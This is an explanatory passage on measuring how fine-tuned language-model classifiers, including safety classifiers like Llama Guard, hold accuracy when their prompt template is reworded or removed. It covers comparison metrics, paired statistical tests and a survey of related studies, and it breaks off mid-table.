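# Robustness of Fine-Tuned Classifiers to Changes in Prompt Format

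## What does it mean to change a classifier's prompt?

Text classification means sorting texts into predefined classes, for example, film reviews into positive and negative, patents into fields of technology, or chat messages into safe and unsafe. One common way to build a classifier is to train a general language model further on labelled examples. During this training, every text usually appears inside the same prompt template, which states what to decide and how to answer. Robustness to prompt format is how well the trained classifier keeps its accuracy (the share of items it labels correctly) when the template changes or is removed.

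A classifier that is accurate with the prompt wording used in training may have learned to tell good reviews from bad ones in general, or only when that wording accompanies the review. Tests that use only that wording cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### How a language model classifies

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Chat models work the same way, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains. To classify text with such a model, a developer arranges the text so that the natural continuation is the name of a class. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) gives a simple arrangement, in which "Text:" and the item are followed by a question about the item's category and then "Answer:". The model's next output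 is the label. The fixed text and layout around each item are the prompt template, and the words or symbols that stand for the classes, such as "yes" and "no", are the label words.

A tester can read the answer in two ways. In free generation, the model writes some text and a small program searches it for a label, though the text may not contain a readable one. In forced choice, the tester picks the allowed label to which the model gives the highest probability. *VRLLM* (2026), which classifies table records written out as text, gets its score directly from the model's values for the tokens 0 and 1.

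Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared three answer formats for one model, Mistral-7B, on patents that can each carry several labels. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed labels against false ones. The model scored 0.262 with single letters as label words and 0.838 with a machine-readable list. They attribute the gap largely to answers that their parsing program could not read and therefore counted as wrong. On patents with one label each, the range was much narrower, from 0.753 to 0.850. These results come from single runs and compare formats with one another rather than changing the format after training, so they are evidence of how much the answer format matters but do not test robustness.

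The other design doesn't use label words. The developer adds an output layer, often called a classification head, which takes the model's internal vector *s* for the last token and computes *Ws + b*, one number per class. A standard formula then turns these numbers into probabilities. Yousefiramandi and Cooney feed their version the bare text, so there is no prompt to change. A developer could also put the text in a template before passing it to a model with a head, and then there would again be a prompt to change. Both designs are in current use. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers in which one version answers an instruction in words and another uses an added head to judge a reply token by token as the reply is generated.

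### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of one task. For a classifier with label words, each example is a filled-in template together with its correct label. Write *p(x)* for the template with item *x* inside it, and *y* for the correct label words. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so as to make the average of

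−log P(*y* | *p(x)*)

as small as possible, which means making the correct label as probable as possible given the filled-in template.

If *p* never varies during training, the formula doesn't constrain what the model does with the same *x* in another template, or in none. Any robustness must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the original model's general competence with language or from the way that what the model learned in fine-tuning happens to generalise.

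Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix *W₀* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

*W₀ + BA*,

in which *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* = 8, this leaves 65,536 numbers to train in place of about 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model is exactly the original one. After training, a developer can add *BA* into *W₀* permanently, and can also subtract it again to recover the original.

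That original is the baseline model, which is the same model without the task-specific fine-tuning, tested on the same items. For example, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety classifier built on Llama2-7b. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, is a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes a classifier that the company made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. As the name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests, a baseline may already have had plenty of training in following instructions, and so may do the task tolerably well without task-specific fine-tuning.

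### The parts of a template

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's classifier for unsafe content in conversations between users and chat assistants. Its template, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives in full, runs in this order:

| Part | What stands there |
|---|---|
| Opening chat markers | Special tokens for the start of the text and the start of a user's turn |
| Instruction | "Check if there is unsafe content in", then the role to judge (User or Agent) and a reference to the policy below |
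| List of categories | Fourteen numbered entries, from "Violent Crimes" to "Code Interpreter Abuse", with or without longer descriptions |
| Item | The conversation to judge, between an opening and a closing tag |
| Answer format | "First line must read 'safe' or 'unsafe'"; after "unsafe", a second line with the violated categories |
| Closing chat markers | Special tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's |

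The closing markers indicate the start of a chat assistant's reply, so the model produces its verdict next. Each marker is a single token in the model's vocabulary. The tags around the categories and the conversation are ordinary text, although they look similar to the markers.

Other developers' templates have much the same structure. The one in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* has a task, a conversation and a response instruction. It includes 23 categories and specifies an answer in JSON.

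The category list is part of the question the classifier has to answer. Inan and colleagues wanted their classifier to consider only the categories listed in its prompt, so in some training examples they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". The same message can therefore be correctly labeled unsafe under one list and safe under another.

### Two things called "prompt"

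In work on safety classifiers, the word "prompt" can mean either the instruction to the classifier or the message that a user sent to a chat assistant, which is part of what the classifier has to judge. Inan and colleagues noticed this ambiguity and used "prompt" for the user's message and "Llama Guard prompt" for the instruction. For the study of classifiers in general, it is more convenient to use "prompt" for the text addressed to the classifier and "user's prompt" for the message being judged.

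Deleting the template from a classifier's prompt removes a description of the task but leaves the item and its correct label unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model can still predict that label.

Deleting the user's prompt, by contrast, can remove information needed to choose the label. Suppose a classifier must label an assistant's reply, "Go ahead, nobody will notice." The reply is harmless if the user asked about leaving a dull party early, but not if they asked about taking money from the till. Without the question, even a careful human could not determine the label. Meta therefore requires the user's message to stay in the conversation when the classifier judges the agent's reply. A fall in accuracy after deleting the user's prompt may only reflect this missing information.

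### Three conditions, two models

The definitions in this section use an invented example. A developer fine-tunes a chat model on film reviews, always with the prompt "Is the following review positive? Answer yes or no." One test review reads: "Two hours I will never get back, though the acting was superb." The correct label is "no".

In the matched condition, the tester uses the template from fine-tuning. In the prompt-free condition, the tester removes the prompt and keeps the review. Forced choice is the natural way to score this condition, since a model that sees only a review might continue writing it instead of classifying it. The tester also has to decide whether to remove the chat markers, and should report the decision, because a review inside a user's turn and a review with nothing around it are different inputs.

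In the swapped-prompt condition, a different prompt replaces the training prompt. A reworded prompt asks for the same task, such as "Did the reviewer like the film? Answer yes or no." The correct label is still "no". A changed-task prompt asks for a different task, such as "Does the following review mention the acting? Answer yes or no." The correct label is now "yes", and a classifier that still answers "no" is performing the task it was trained on. Scoring against the original labels would wrongly count that answer as correct.

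*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) gives examples of reworded prompts for film reviews. The standard prompt ends in "Sentiment:". A second version puts a question about the sentiment before the review and ends in "Answer:". A third ends in "Label:" and replaces the label words "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad". The third version still asks for the same judgement, but it changes both the final cue and the label words, so a change in accuracy would not show which of the two was responsible.

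The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it changes the task. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" if the instruction says "User" and "unsafe" if it says "Agent", so changing only the role name can produce a changed-task prompt. A developer could, however, rewrite the whole film-review instruction without changing any correct label.

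Crossing the conditions with the two models gives six accuracies to measure, all on the same reviews:

| | Matched condition | Prompt-free condition | Swapped-prompt condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | | | |
| Fine-tuned classifier | | | |

The last column needs separate results for reworded and changed-task prompts, for the reason just given. The baseline row helps interpret a low figure for the fine-tuned classifier, since the new prompt might be a bad one for any model, fine-tuned or not.

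### Why the prompt changes in practice

Templates change when developers release new versions. The first Llama Guard template, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, has the model assess the User or the Agent in the conversation. The template in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* restricts this to "ONLY THE LAST" message from that role, which could change the correct label for a conversation with an unsafe message early on and a harmless one at the end. Category numbers also changed between versions. Hate was S9 in Llama Guard 2, but in the Llama Guard 3 list in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a new defamation category moved Hate to S10, and S9 became Indiscriminate Weapons.

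Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for two of the Llama Guard 3 models. The prompt wording is nearly the same, but the chat markers are different, so software with the old markers written into it would send the new model an input outside its documented format. Wording can also vary within a single page of documentation. The Llama Guard 4 template has "according to our safety policy", but the worked example further down omits the "to". The missing word probably doesn't matter much, though only a test could show whether it does.

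Software can change a prompt's format unintentionally. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* warns that using a chat format other than the training one usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", silent because nothing crashes. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly harm a deployed model. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) measured a more modest effect on Llama-3.1, where a software call that applied the chat template in two pieces duplicated some special tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The Laguna passage concerns agents and the *Knowledge Packs* figure concerns question answering, so neither shows how much a classifier's performance would fall.

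Reuse is a third, often deliberate, source of change. Inan and colleagues expected other teams to put their own categories into the template. A company that does so has usually written a changed-task prompt, whether or not it realizes this.

Evaluators also change the prompt, because they use different harnesses, the software that builds the prompts for a test, runs the model and scores the answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the prompt among the choices that make two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that evaluation libraries use different wordings even for GPQA-Diamond, an established test. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests the effect of applying the chat template on mathematics questions. With the content of the prompt held constant,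 applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models, typically by a substantial amount. Another group's code applies the template to some models but not to others. If two evaluators differed in this way when testing a fine-tuned classifier, their results could belong in different cells of the table above, even though each reported the result simply as the classifier's accuracy.

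## How is a fine-tuned classifier compared with its baseline?

A tester can use a few subtractions and one division to calculate, from the table's six accuracies (two models in three conditions), how much of the benefit of fine-tuning remains when the prompt changes. *B* is the baseline's accuracy, *F* is the fine-tuned classifier's, *m* is the matched condition and *c* is any other condition.

| Measure | Formula |
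|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, fine-tuned classifier | *F*(*m*) − *F*(*c*) |
| Accuracy drop, baseline | *B*(*m*) − *B*(*c*) |
| Gain over the baseline in *c* | *F*(*c*) − *B*(*c*) |
| Retained gain | [*F*(*c*) − *B*(*c*)] / [*F*(*m*) − *B*(*m*)] |
| Extra drop | [*F*(*m*) − *F*(*c*)] − [*B*(*m*) − *B*(*c*)] |

Suppose the film-review test has 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and the tester gets the following (invented) accuracies:

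| | Matched | Prompt-free | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 72% | 66% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned accuracy | 92% | 80% | 62% |
| Gain, in points | 20 | 14 | −9 |
| Baseline's drop, in points | | 6 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier's drop, in points | | 12 | 30 |
| Extra drop, in points | | 6 | 29 |
| Retained gain | | 70% | −45% |

When the prompt is removed, the fine-tuned classifier loses 12 points and the baseline loses 6, so only half of the classifier's drop is specific to the fine-tuned model. When the prompt is reworded, the baseline loses only 1 point, so the new wording is probably not a bad prompt in general. The fine-tuned classifier loses 30 points with the same wording and ends up 9 points below the untuned baseline.

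The extra drop also equals the matched gain minus the gain in the other condition, which gives 20 − 14 = 6 and 20 − (−9) = 29. In this example, an extra drop of 20 points would mean that no gain was left. The retained gain expresses the same information on a relative scale, so it is unreliable when the matched gain is small. If fine-tuning adds 2 points in the matched condition and 1 point elsewhere, the retained gain is 50%, but changing ten answers in a thousand could move it to 0 or 100%. It's safer to report the point values next to the percentage.

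### The same items in every cell

The tester uses the same 1,000 reviews in all six cells. If the matched and reworded conditions used different reviews, a drop in the reworded condition might only mean that its reviews were harder. Giving the two models different reviews would cause the same problem.

It also lets the tester see which answers changed. The fine-tuned classifier's drop of 30 points is a net loss of 300 reviews, which could have come about like this:

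| | Right with reworded prompt | Wrong with reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with training prompt | 590 | 330 |
| Wrong with training prompt | 30 | 50 |

McNemar's test asks whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the 360 reviews that one condition gets right and the other wrong, because the other 640 carry no information about which condition is better. If the two prompts were equally good, losses and wins would be equally likely, and there would be about 180 of each. With *l* items lost and *w* won, the statistic is

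(|*l* − *w*| − 1)² / (*l* + *w*) = (|330 − 30| − 1)² / 360 = 299² / 360 ≈ 248.3.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to compare two ways of scoring one model on the same sentence pairs. The 1 corrects for approximating whole-number counts with a continuous curve (the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). If there were no real difference between the two methods, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 248.3 is very strong evidence that they differ.

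The approximation is poor when few answers change. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses an exact version that treats each changed item as a fair coin toss. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, switches to the exact version when fewer than 25 items change. If a classifier loses nine correct answers and gains three, that is weak evidence of deterioration, because twelve fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 14.6% of the time.

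Pairing also makes the estimate of a drop more precise, especially when few answers change. If the baseline's one-point drop consists of 40 reviews lost and 30 won, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the drop) is 0.8 points, whereas a tester who ignored the pairing would calculate 2.0. For the fine-tuned classifier, whose answers change on 360 reviews, the standard error is 1.6 points with pairing and 1.8 without, so pairing makes little difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences question by question for this reason. This requires the individual results, but published papers often give only the totals.

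A drop can be real even if McNemar's test doesn't find it significant. The baseline's 40 losses and 30 wins give a statistic of only 1.16, but those counts are also compatible with a true drop of 2.5 points. To claim that a new prompt makes no practical difference, the tester should set a tolerable margin in advance and check that the whole uncertainty interval lies inside it. The usual pair of one-sided tests at 5% corresponds to the 90% interval, which here runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. The baseline therefore passes with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2.

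### Items, training runs and prompts

McNemar's test compares two cells, but the extra drop involves four, which a bootstrap can handle. The computer draws 1,000 reviews at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each review's six right-or-wrong marks together. It recalculates every measure, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each measure as its interval. If the two models' changes were unrelated across reviews, the interval for the extra drop of 29 points would run from about 25 to 33 points.

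Resampling single items assumes that they are independent. Several reviews of one film are not fully independent, and five rewordings of a prompt around the same review certainly aren't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Such a correction can widen the interval considerably. One test set in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), TB-Dense, has 1,427 items from only nine documents. Treating the items as independent gave an interval of −2.0 to +3.8 points for the difference between two prompt-search methods, while treating the document as the unit gave −4.4 to +5.4.

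The interval describes only one trained model, however many items the tester resamples. Training again with a different random seed, which controls things like the order of the examples, would produce a different classifier. Šuppa and Kopčan used three seeds each to fine-tune encoders, smaller models that read a text and pass it to a classification head. The scores on TB-Dense ranged from 23.1 to 41.5.

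Classifiers that score about equally well in the matched condition can still differ in robustness. In *CrisisSense-LLM*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to sort disaster-related tweets. Two checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during the same training run, scored 58.4% and 58.1% with the training template. They scored 43.8% and 34.5% with a template that put Llama's chat markers and a short system message around nearly the same instructions. On 1,453 test tweets, that 9-point gap is much too large to be sampling noise. The reported drop would have been about 15 or 24 points, depending on which checkpoint was tested. Both checkpoints came from one run, so they don't show how much separate runs would differ, but they do suggest that results from a single trained model are weak evidence about robustness.

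The choice of prompt is a further source of variation. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models with several templates per task and found that one template was rarely the best or worst for all examples. On average, 54% of the variability in the results for single examples came from the interaction between template and example, that is, from particular wordings suiting particular items. One reworded prompt is therefore a small sample of possible rewordings. Suppose the tester in the invented example adds four more, on which the fine-tuned classifier scores 79, 85, 88 and 90%, while the baseline stays at 71%. The mean for the five prompts is 80.8%, and the retained gain is 49% instead of −45%. The original prompt is still a real failure, and the tester should report it, but it no longer describes rewording in general. (The spread across prompts, called instruction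 sensitivity, is a measure in its own right.)

Testing many prompts also produces some statistically significant drops by chance. The Holm correction, which Šuppa and Kopčan use, guards against this by comparing the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05/*k*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### The floor

On a balanced test with two classes, guessing or always answering "yes" gives about 50% accuracy, which is the practical lower limit in forced choice. The invented baseline starts at 72% and can lose about 22 points before it reaches that limit, while the fine-tuned classifier can lose about 42. If a nonsensical prompt reduced both models to guessing, the fine-tuned classifier would drop 20 points more than the baseline simply because it started 20 points higher. A retained gain of 0% describes that result better than the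 extra drop does. In free generation, accuracy can fall to zero because unreadable answers count as wrong.

The number of classes matters too. An accuracy of 60% is a modest improvement over guessing when there are two classes and a large one when there are four. *Continued Pretraining for Better Zero- and Few-Shot Promptability* (2022) therefore measured relative improvement over guessing. On this measure, 60% accuracy is a 20% improvement with two classes and a 140% improvement with four.

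When classes are unbalanced, the floor is the share of the largest class. If 90% of the reviews were positive, a classifier that answered "yes" to everything under a new prompt would still score 90%. If it had scored 92% before, the small drop would make it look highly robust. Using a balanced test set or averaging the accuracies for the separate classes avoids this problem.

Some published baselines do no better than guessing or always giving the most common answer. One task of Yin and colleagues' tweet classifier is to decide whether a tweet is informative. Their reported precision and recall imply that about 62% of the test tweets are, so always answering "informative" would score about 62%. The untuned Llama 2 chat model scored 53.4%. Raja and Vats gave three untuned GPT-2 models five labelled film reviews in the prompt, and the models scored 48.5, 49.5 and 53.5% on 200 test reviews.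 Guessing would usually score between 43 and 57% on a balanced set of that size. The fine-tuned versions scored 82 to 87%, which is a real achievement, but they were in effect compared with guessing.

### What makes a baseline fair?

A baseline can score badly for reasons that have little to do with the task. Yin and colleagues report that fine-tuning made their classifier nearly 15 times as accurate as the baseline, 63.8% against 4.27%. Their task has three parts, and a tweet counts as correct only if all three are right. The untuned chat model scored 29.2, 53.4 and 23.9% on the parts, which would give 3.7% for the whole if its errors were independent. The strict scoring therefore accounts for much of the ratio. The untuned Llama 2 base model, the version without chat training, scored 0% because none of its answers was readable, and the paper's example of its output is garbled Android code.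 This shows that the model could not follow the answer format, but not whether it could tell a flood from a fire. Making it choose from a fixed set of answers would have partly tested that. The 63.8% also comes from a vote among eight checkpoints, whereas the baseline used no voting. The best single checkpoint scored 61.3%.

A fair baseline needs at least the same items and scoring method as the fine-tuned classifier, a reasonable chance of producing a valid answer, and a decent prompt. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that models gave label words the highest scores when the prompt contained instructions or worked examples. A prompt with neither may give a capable model no indication of which words count as answers. Fine-tuning supplies that information through the training examples, so if the baseline never receives it, the measured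 gain includes the benefit of learning which answers are valid.

Adding examples to the baseline prompt can improve the score as much as fine-tuning does. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), language models sorted German survey answers by the respondent's reason for taking part. For both open models, adding labelled examples to the prompt raised macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) by 0.18. Fine-tuning a GPT model raised it by 0.16 over the prompt with examples. These figures come from different models, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but comparing the fine-tuned model with a prompt without examples could easily have doubled the apparent benefit of fine-tuning.

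The baseline's prompt should depend on the purpose of the comparison. To isolate the effect of changing the weights, both models should get the same prompt in each column, as in the table above. To judge whether fine-tuning was worth the trouble, the baseline should get the best prompt the tester can find using validation items, which are labelled items kept apart from the test. That prompt may not be the best one for the fine-tuned model. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tried three prompt versions for judging legal answers, and version 3 was the most accurate for the baseline and version 2 for the fine-tuned model. Prompt choice markedly affected the baseline but had little effect on the fine-tuned models, so a careless choice would have hurt mainly the baseline.

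A poor baseline can also make the retained gain too low or too high, depending on the condition in which it is poor. If a clumsy prompt had caused the invented baseline to score 55% in the matched condition, the matched gain would be 37 points and the prompt-free retained gain would fall from 70% to 38%. If the baseline had instead scored 50% in the prompt-free condition, the retained gain there would be 150%. This second error is easy to make, because an untuned model given only a review has no instruction to produce a verdict.

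### What better prompts recover without fine-tuning

Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much of a trained classifier's advantage a prompted model can recover. They replaced the classifier or other predictor in 24 papers from computational linguistics conferences with Jev, TypeSafe's model. Jev takes an input and a question and returns a probability for each allowed answer. Across the resulting 46 test sets, they kept each paper's test split, label definitions and metric, with some reconstruction where data were missing.

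With a prompt alone, Jev scored no more than 0.5 points below the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all 8 test sets where the paper's method had not learned from the paper's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

They then allowed 500 labelled training examples, plus 376 to 1,000 validation examples, for 13 test configurations on which the prompt alone had fallen short. Calibration, which takes the fewest resources, keeps the question as it is and adjusts the probabilities, for instance to correct a model that chooses one class too often. The next step is a search for better questions. In each of four rounds, a language model receives the current best questions and the worst errors and proposes 20 variants. Jev answers them, and a small logistic regression learns to predict the label from its answers. The search scores each question by how well the regression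 predicts the label, so a question can be useful even when Jev's own answer to it is wrong.

They report results as the share of the gap closed:

(score − prompt-only score) / (paper's score − prompt-only score).

On one set of tweets, where the task is to identify the writer's stance, prompt-only Jev scored 60.7 and the paper's method 81.2, a gap of 20.5 points. Calibration reached 62.0 and closed 6% of it. Optimised questions reached 77.7 and closed 83%. LoRA fine-tuning of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same 500 training labels reached 79.5, or 92%. The medians for all 13 configurations were:

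| Method | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 23% |
| Calibration and optimised questions | 72% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% |

The 72% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 41 to 97%. The researchers picked eight of the configurations for their large gaps and developed the search on those eight while looking at the test scores. This would normally be a reason to distrust the figure, but the median was again 72% when they ran the finished search on five more configurations, selected by a fixed rule. The LoRA result comes from one seed.

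The 97% has a different weakness as a measure of what fine-tuning adds. It is measured from Jev's score, but the fine-tuned model is Qwen, so it mixes the effect of training with the difference between the two models. The study also contains the better comparison, in which Qwen with its original weights answers the optimised questions and a logistic regression turns the answers into labels. LoRA scored higher than this baseline on all 13 configurations, by between 1.6 and 23.6 points (median 4.6), and eight of the differences were significant after the Holm correction. The optimised questions and the regression had already raised Qwen's scores by a pooled 22.2 points over its plain prompt, so comparing LoRA with the plain prompt would have wrongly attributed that gain to fine-tuning. Even the better comparison may slightly overstate LoRA's advantage, because the search had tailored the questions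 to Jev.

A single adjustment to a baseline can greatly reduce the improvement measured against it. In one configuration, the task is to grade the language of student essays. Scores measure agreement, with chance at about 0 and perfect agreement at 100. Jev's plain question scored 4.4, but the same question scored 35.6 when Šuppa and Kopčan used training labels to set the cut-offs between grades. Optimised questions improved on the first score by about 54 points and on the second by about 21.

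### Who has filled in the table?

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that fills all six cells of the table, though one may exist elsewhere. Several fill some of the cells, and Martin and Roger (2026) come closest with *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They tested Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning as detectors of harmful requests and of dangerous actions by AI agents, using the training prompt, a paraphrase and a changed-task prompt. Their main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold for answering "yes", so it can stay the same while accuracy falls, and one can't convert it into the accuracy drops defined above.

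| Study | Baseline, matched | Baseline, reworded | Fine-tuned, matched | Fine-tuned, reworded | Prompt-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | AUC | AUC | AUC | AUC | no |
| Raja and Vats | yes, with examples in the prompt | yes, with examples in the prompt | yes | yes | no |
| Yin and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Šuppa and Kopčan | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Raja and Vats tested both the fine-tuned and baseline models on three prompts, but they report the accuracy for each prompt only in a chart, and their baselines performed close to chance. Yin and colleagues report the largest drop of the four, from 59.3% to 28.0% for a LoRA classifier, but they didn't test the untuned model on the second template, so we can't tell how much of the 31-point drop exceeds what that model would have lost. The untuned model scored only 4.27% on the first template, so it could not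 have dropped by more than 4.27 points.

None of the four studies reports a prompt-free result for either model, so none has a real figure corresponding to the 70% in the invented example. The work involved can hardly be the obstacle, because for a LoRA classifier the tester already has the baseline, and the whole table takes six passes over the same test items.

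## Does accuracy hold when the prompt is reworded?

Accuracy can hold or drop sharply, because training with one fixed prompt doesn't constrain the answers to other prompts. The film-review classifier from the earlier example might have learned any of three rules that give the same answers on the training examples: answer questions about films more accurately, judge whether a review is positive whatever the prompt, or make that judgement only after the training prompt.

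High accuracy on reworded prompts is evidence that a classifier doesn't need the exact prompt it was trained with. It isn't evidence that the classifier uses the prompt at all, because rewording leaves the correct labels unchanged, and a classifier that ignores its prompt can still be accurate. Martin and Roger did find fine-tuned models that fail to follow a completely changed classification prompt.

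There is some reason to expect what the model learned to carry over to a reworded prompt, because the weights that fine-tuning changes process every input. If the original model already treats "Is this review positive?" and "Did the reviewer like the film?" as nearly the same question, fine-tuning that improves its answers to one should also improve its answers to the other. *Amuro and Char* (2024) is consistent with this. The study fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model OLMo from different stages of pre-training, the general training on text before fine-tuning. It then tested them in the fine-tuning format, in a bare input-and-output format and with a written instruction. Matching the fine-tuning format was crucial for checkpoints from early in pre-training, which suggests that they had not yet learned to follow instructions.

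However, a template that never varies is a reliable signal, and the model may learn to rely on it for the new behaviour. The forum post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that consistent patterns in training data, such as a fixed system prompt or particular formatting tokens, can make a model learn behaviour that depends on those patterns being present. This can happen in a classifier only if the model can tell prompt formats apart when it produces its answer, which untuned models can do very well.

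### Sensitivity before task-specific fine-tuning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave Llama 2 7B the same items in ten formats that differed only in details like spacing, capital letters and punctuation. They recorded the model's last internal vector before it began to answer, reduced its 4,096 numbers to 100, and trained a small classifier to identify the format from them. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for guessing. The vector therefore contains the information needed for a rule that depends on format, but this doesn't show that a fine-tuned model uses it.

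The same study measured how much such details change the accuracy of untuned models. Sclar and colleagues took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, put one or five labelled examples in the prompt, and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. On a task that sorts short passages into four kinds of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four classes would usually score about 25%, so with the colons the model must have been choosing wrong labels fairly systematically. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so testers can't rely on one format for all models.

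These models are from 2023, but the problem persists. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses LLaDA-Instruct, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and asks it a separate question about each possible label. On Reuters news articles, asking about the "main topic of article" instead of what the text "expresses" raised the micro-F1 score, which pools all the yes-or-no decisions, from 60.6 to 80.5. The macro-F1 score, which gives every label equal weight, rose only from 67.2 to 68.8, so the improvement was mostly on common labels. The new question also arguably fits the task better, since a news article can be about crude oil but doesn't "express" it. On European Union legal documents, however, the original wording scored higher than all three alternatives.

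General instruction training seems to reduce the problem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked inside the answers of 50 open models. They start from a score *v*, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer, and recalculate it with different words of the question masked. An interaction is the part of the score that appears only when certain words occur together. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, it is

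*v*(green, hand) − *v*(green) − *v*(hand) + *v*(neither).

They then compare the interactions under two templates that differ only in details such as letter case and separators. For each interaction large enough to matter, they divide the change by the average size of its effects under the two templates, so an unchanged interaction scores 0 and one that reverses sign scores 2. The 50 models' average scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Almost all the instruct and chat models scored lower than the base models they came from, which means they were more stable. The improvement was greatest for interactions among few words and small for interactions among many.

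Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions in their examples reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Requiring interactions to stay stable is a much stricter standard than accuracy, and someone who only needs correct labels may not care how the model reaches them. The comparison is also weak evidence about fine-tuning with a fixed prompt, because instruct models normally train on many different tasks and wordings, whereas a classifier may see a single wording thousands of times.

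### Ranking passages with ten unseen instructions

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Jaekeol Choi, 2026) is the most direct test of fixed-prompt training. It fine-tunes models with one instruction and tests them before and after with ten other instructions for the same task.

Choi fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to label a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" depending on whether it answers a search query. The training used LoRA and 10,000 query-passage pairs from the MS MARCO collection. Each training run used a single instruction. A short one asks whether the passage "answers the query". A detailed one adds that the answer must be direct and substantial, and that a passage merely on the same topic is irrelevant. GPT-5.5 drafted candidate test instructions, which were then checked manually to make sure the task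 and label words stayed the same. None of the ten test instructions exactly matches a training instruction.

Choi scored the models on how well they ranked passages. For query *q* and passage *p*, the ranking score is

*s*(*q*, *p*) = log P(Relevant | *q*, *p*) − log P(Irrelevant | *q*, *p*).

For each test query, the model reorders the same 100 passages, which a keyword search had found, from the highest *s* to the lowest. The measure of success is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. In its usual form, it starts from

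DCG@10 = *g*₁/log₂2 + *g*₂/log₂3 + … + *g*₁₀/log₂11,

where *gᵢ* is larger the more relevant the passage in place *i* is. Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives a score from 0 to 1. If a query had only one relevant passage, the score would be 1 with that passage in first place, 0.5 in third, about 0.29 in tenth and 0 anywhere lower.

Instruction sensitivity, *S*, is the standard deviation of a model's ten nDCG@10 scores, one for each test instruction. The effect of fine-tuning on it is

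Δ*S* = *S* after fine-tuning − *S* before.

A negative Δ*S* means that the choice of wording matters less after training. *S* ignores the level of performance, so a model that did equally badly with all ten instructions would have a sensitivity of 0. It therefore needs to be read alongside the mean:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nDCG@10, baseline | 0.375 | 0.638 | 0.710 |
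| Mean, trained with short instruction | 0.524 | 0.724 | 0.741 |
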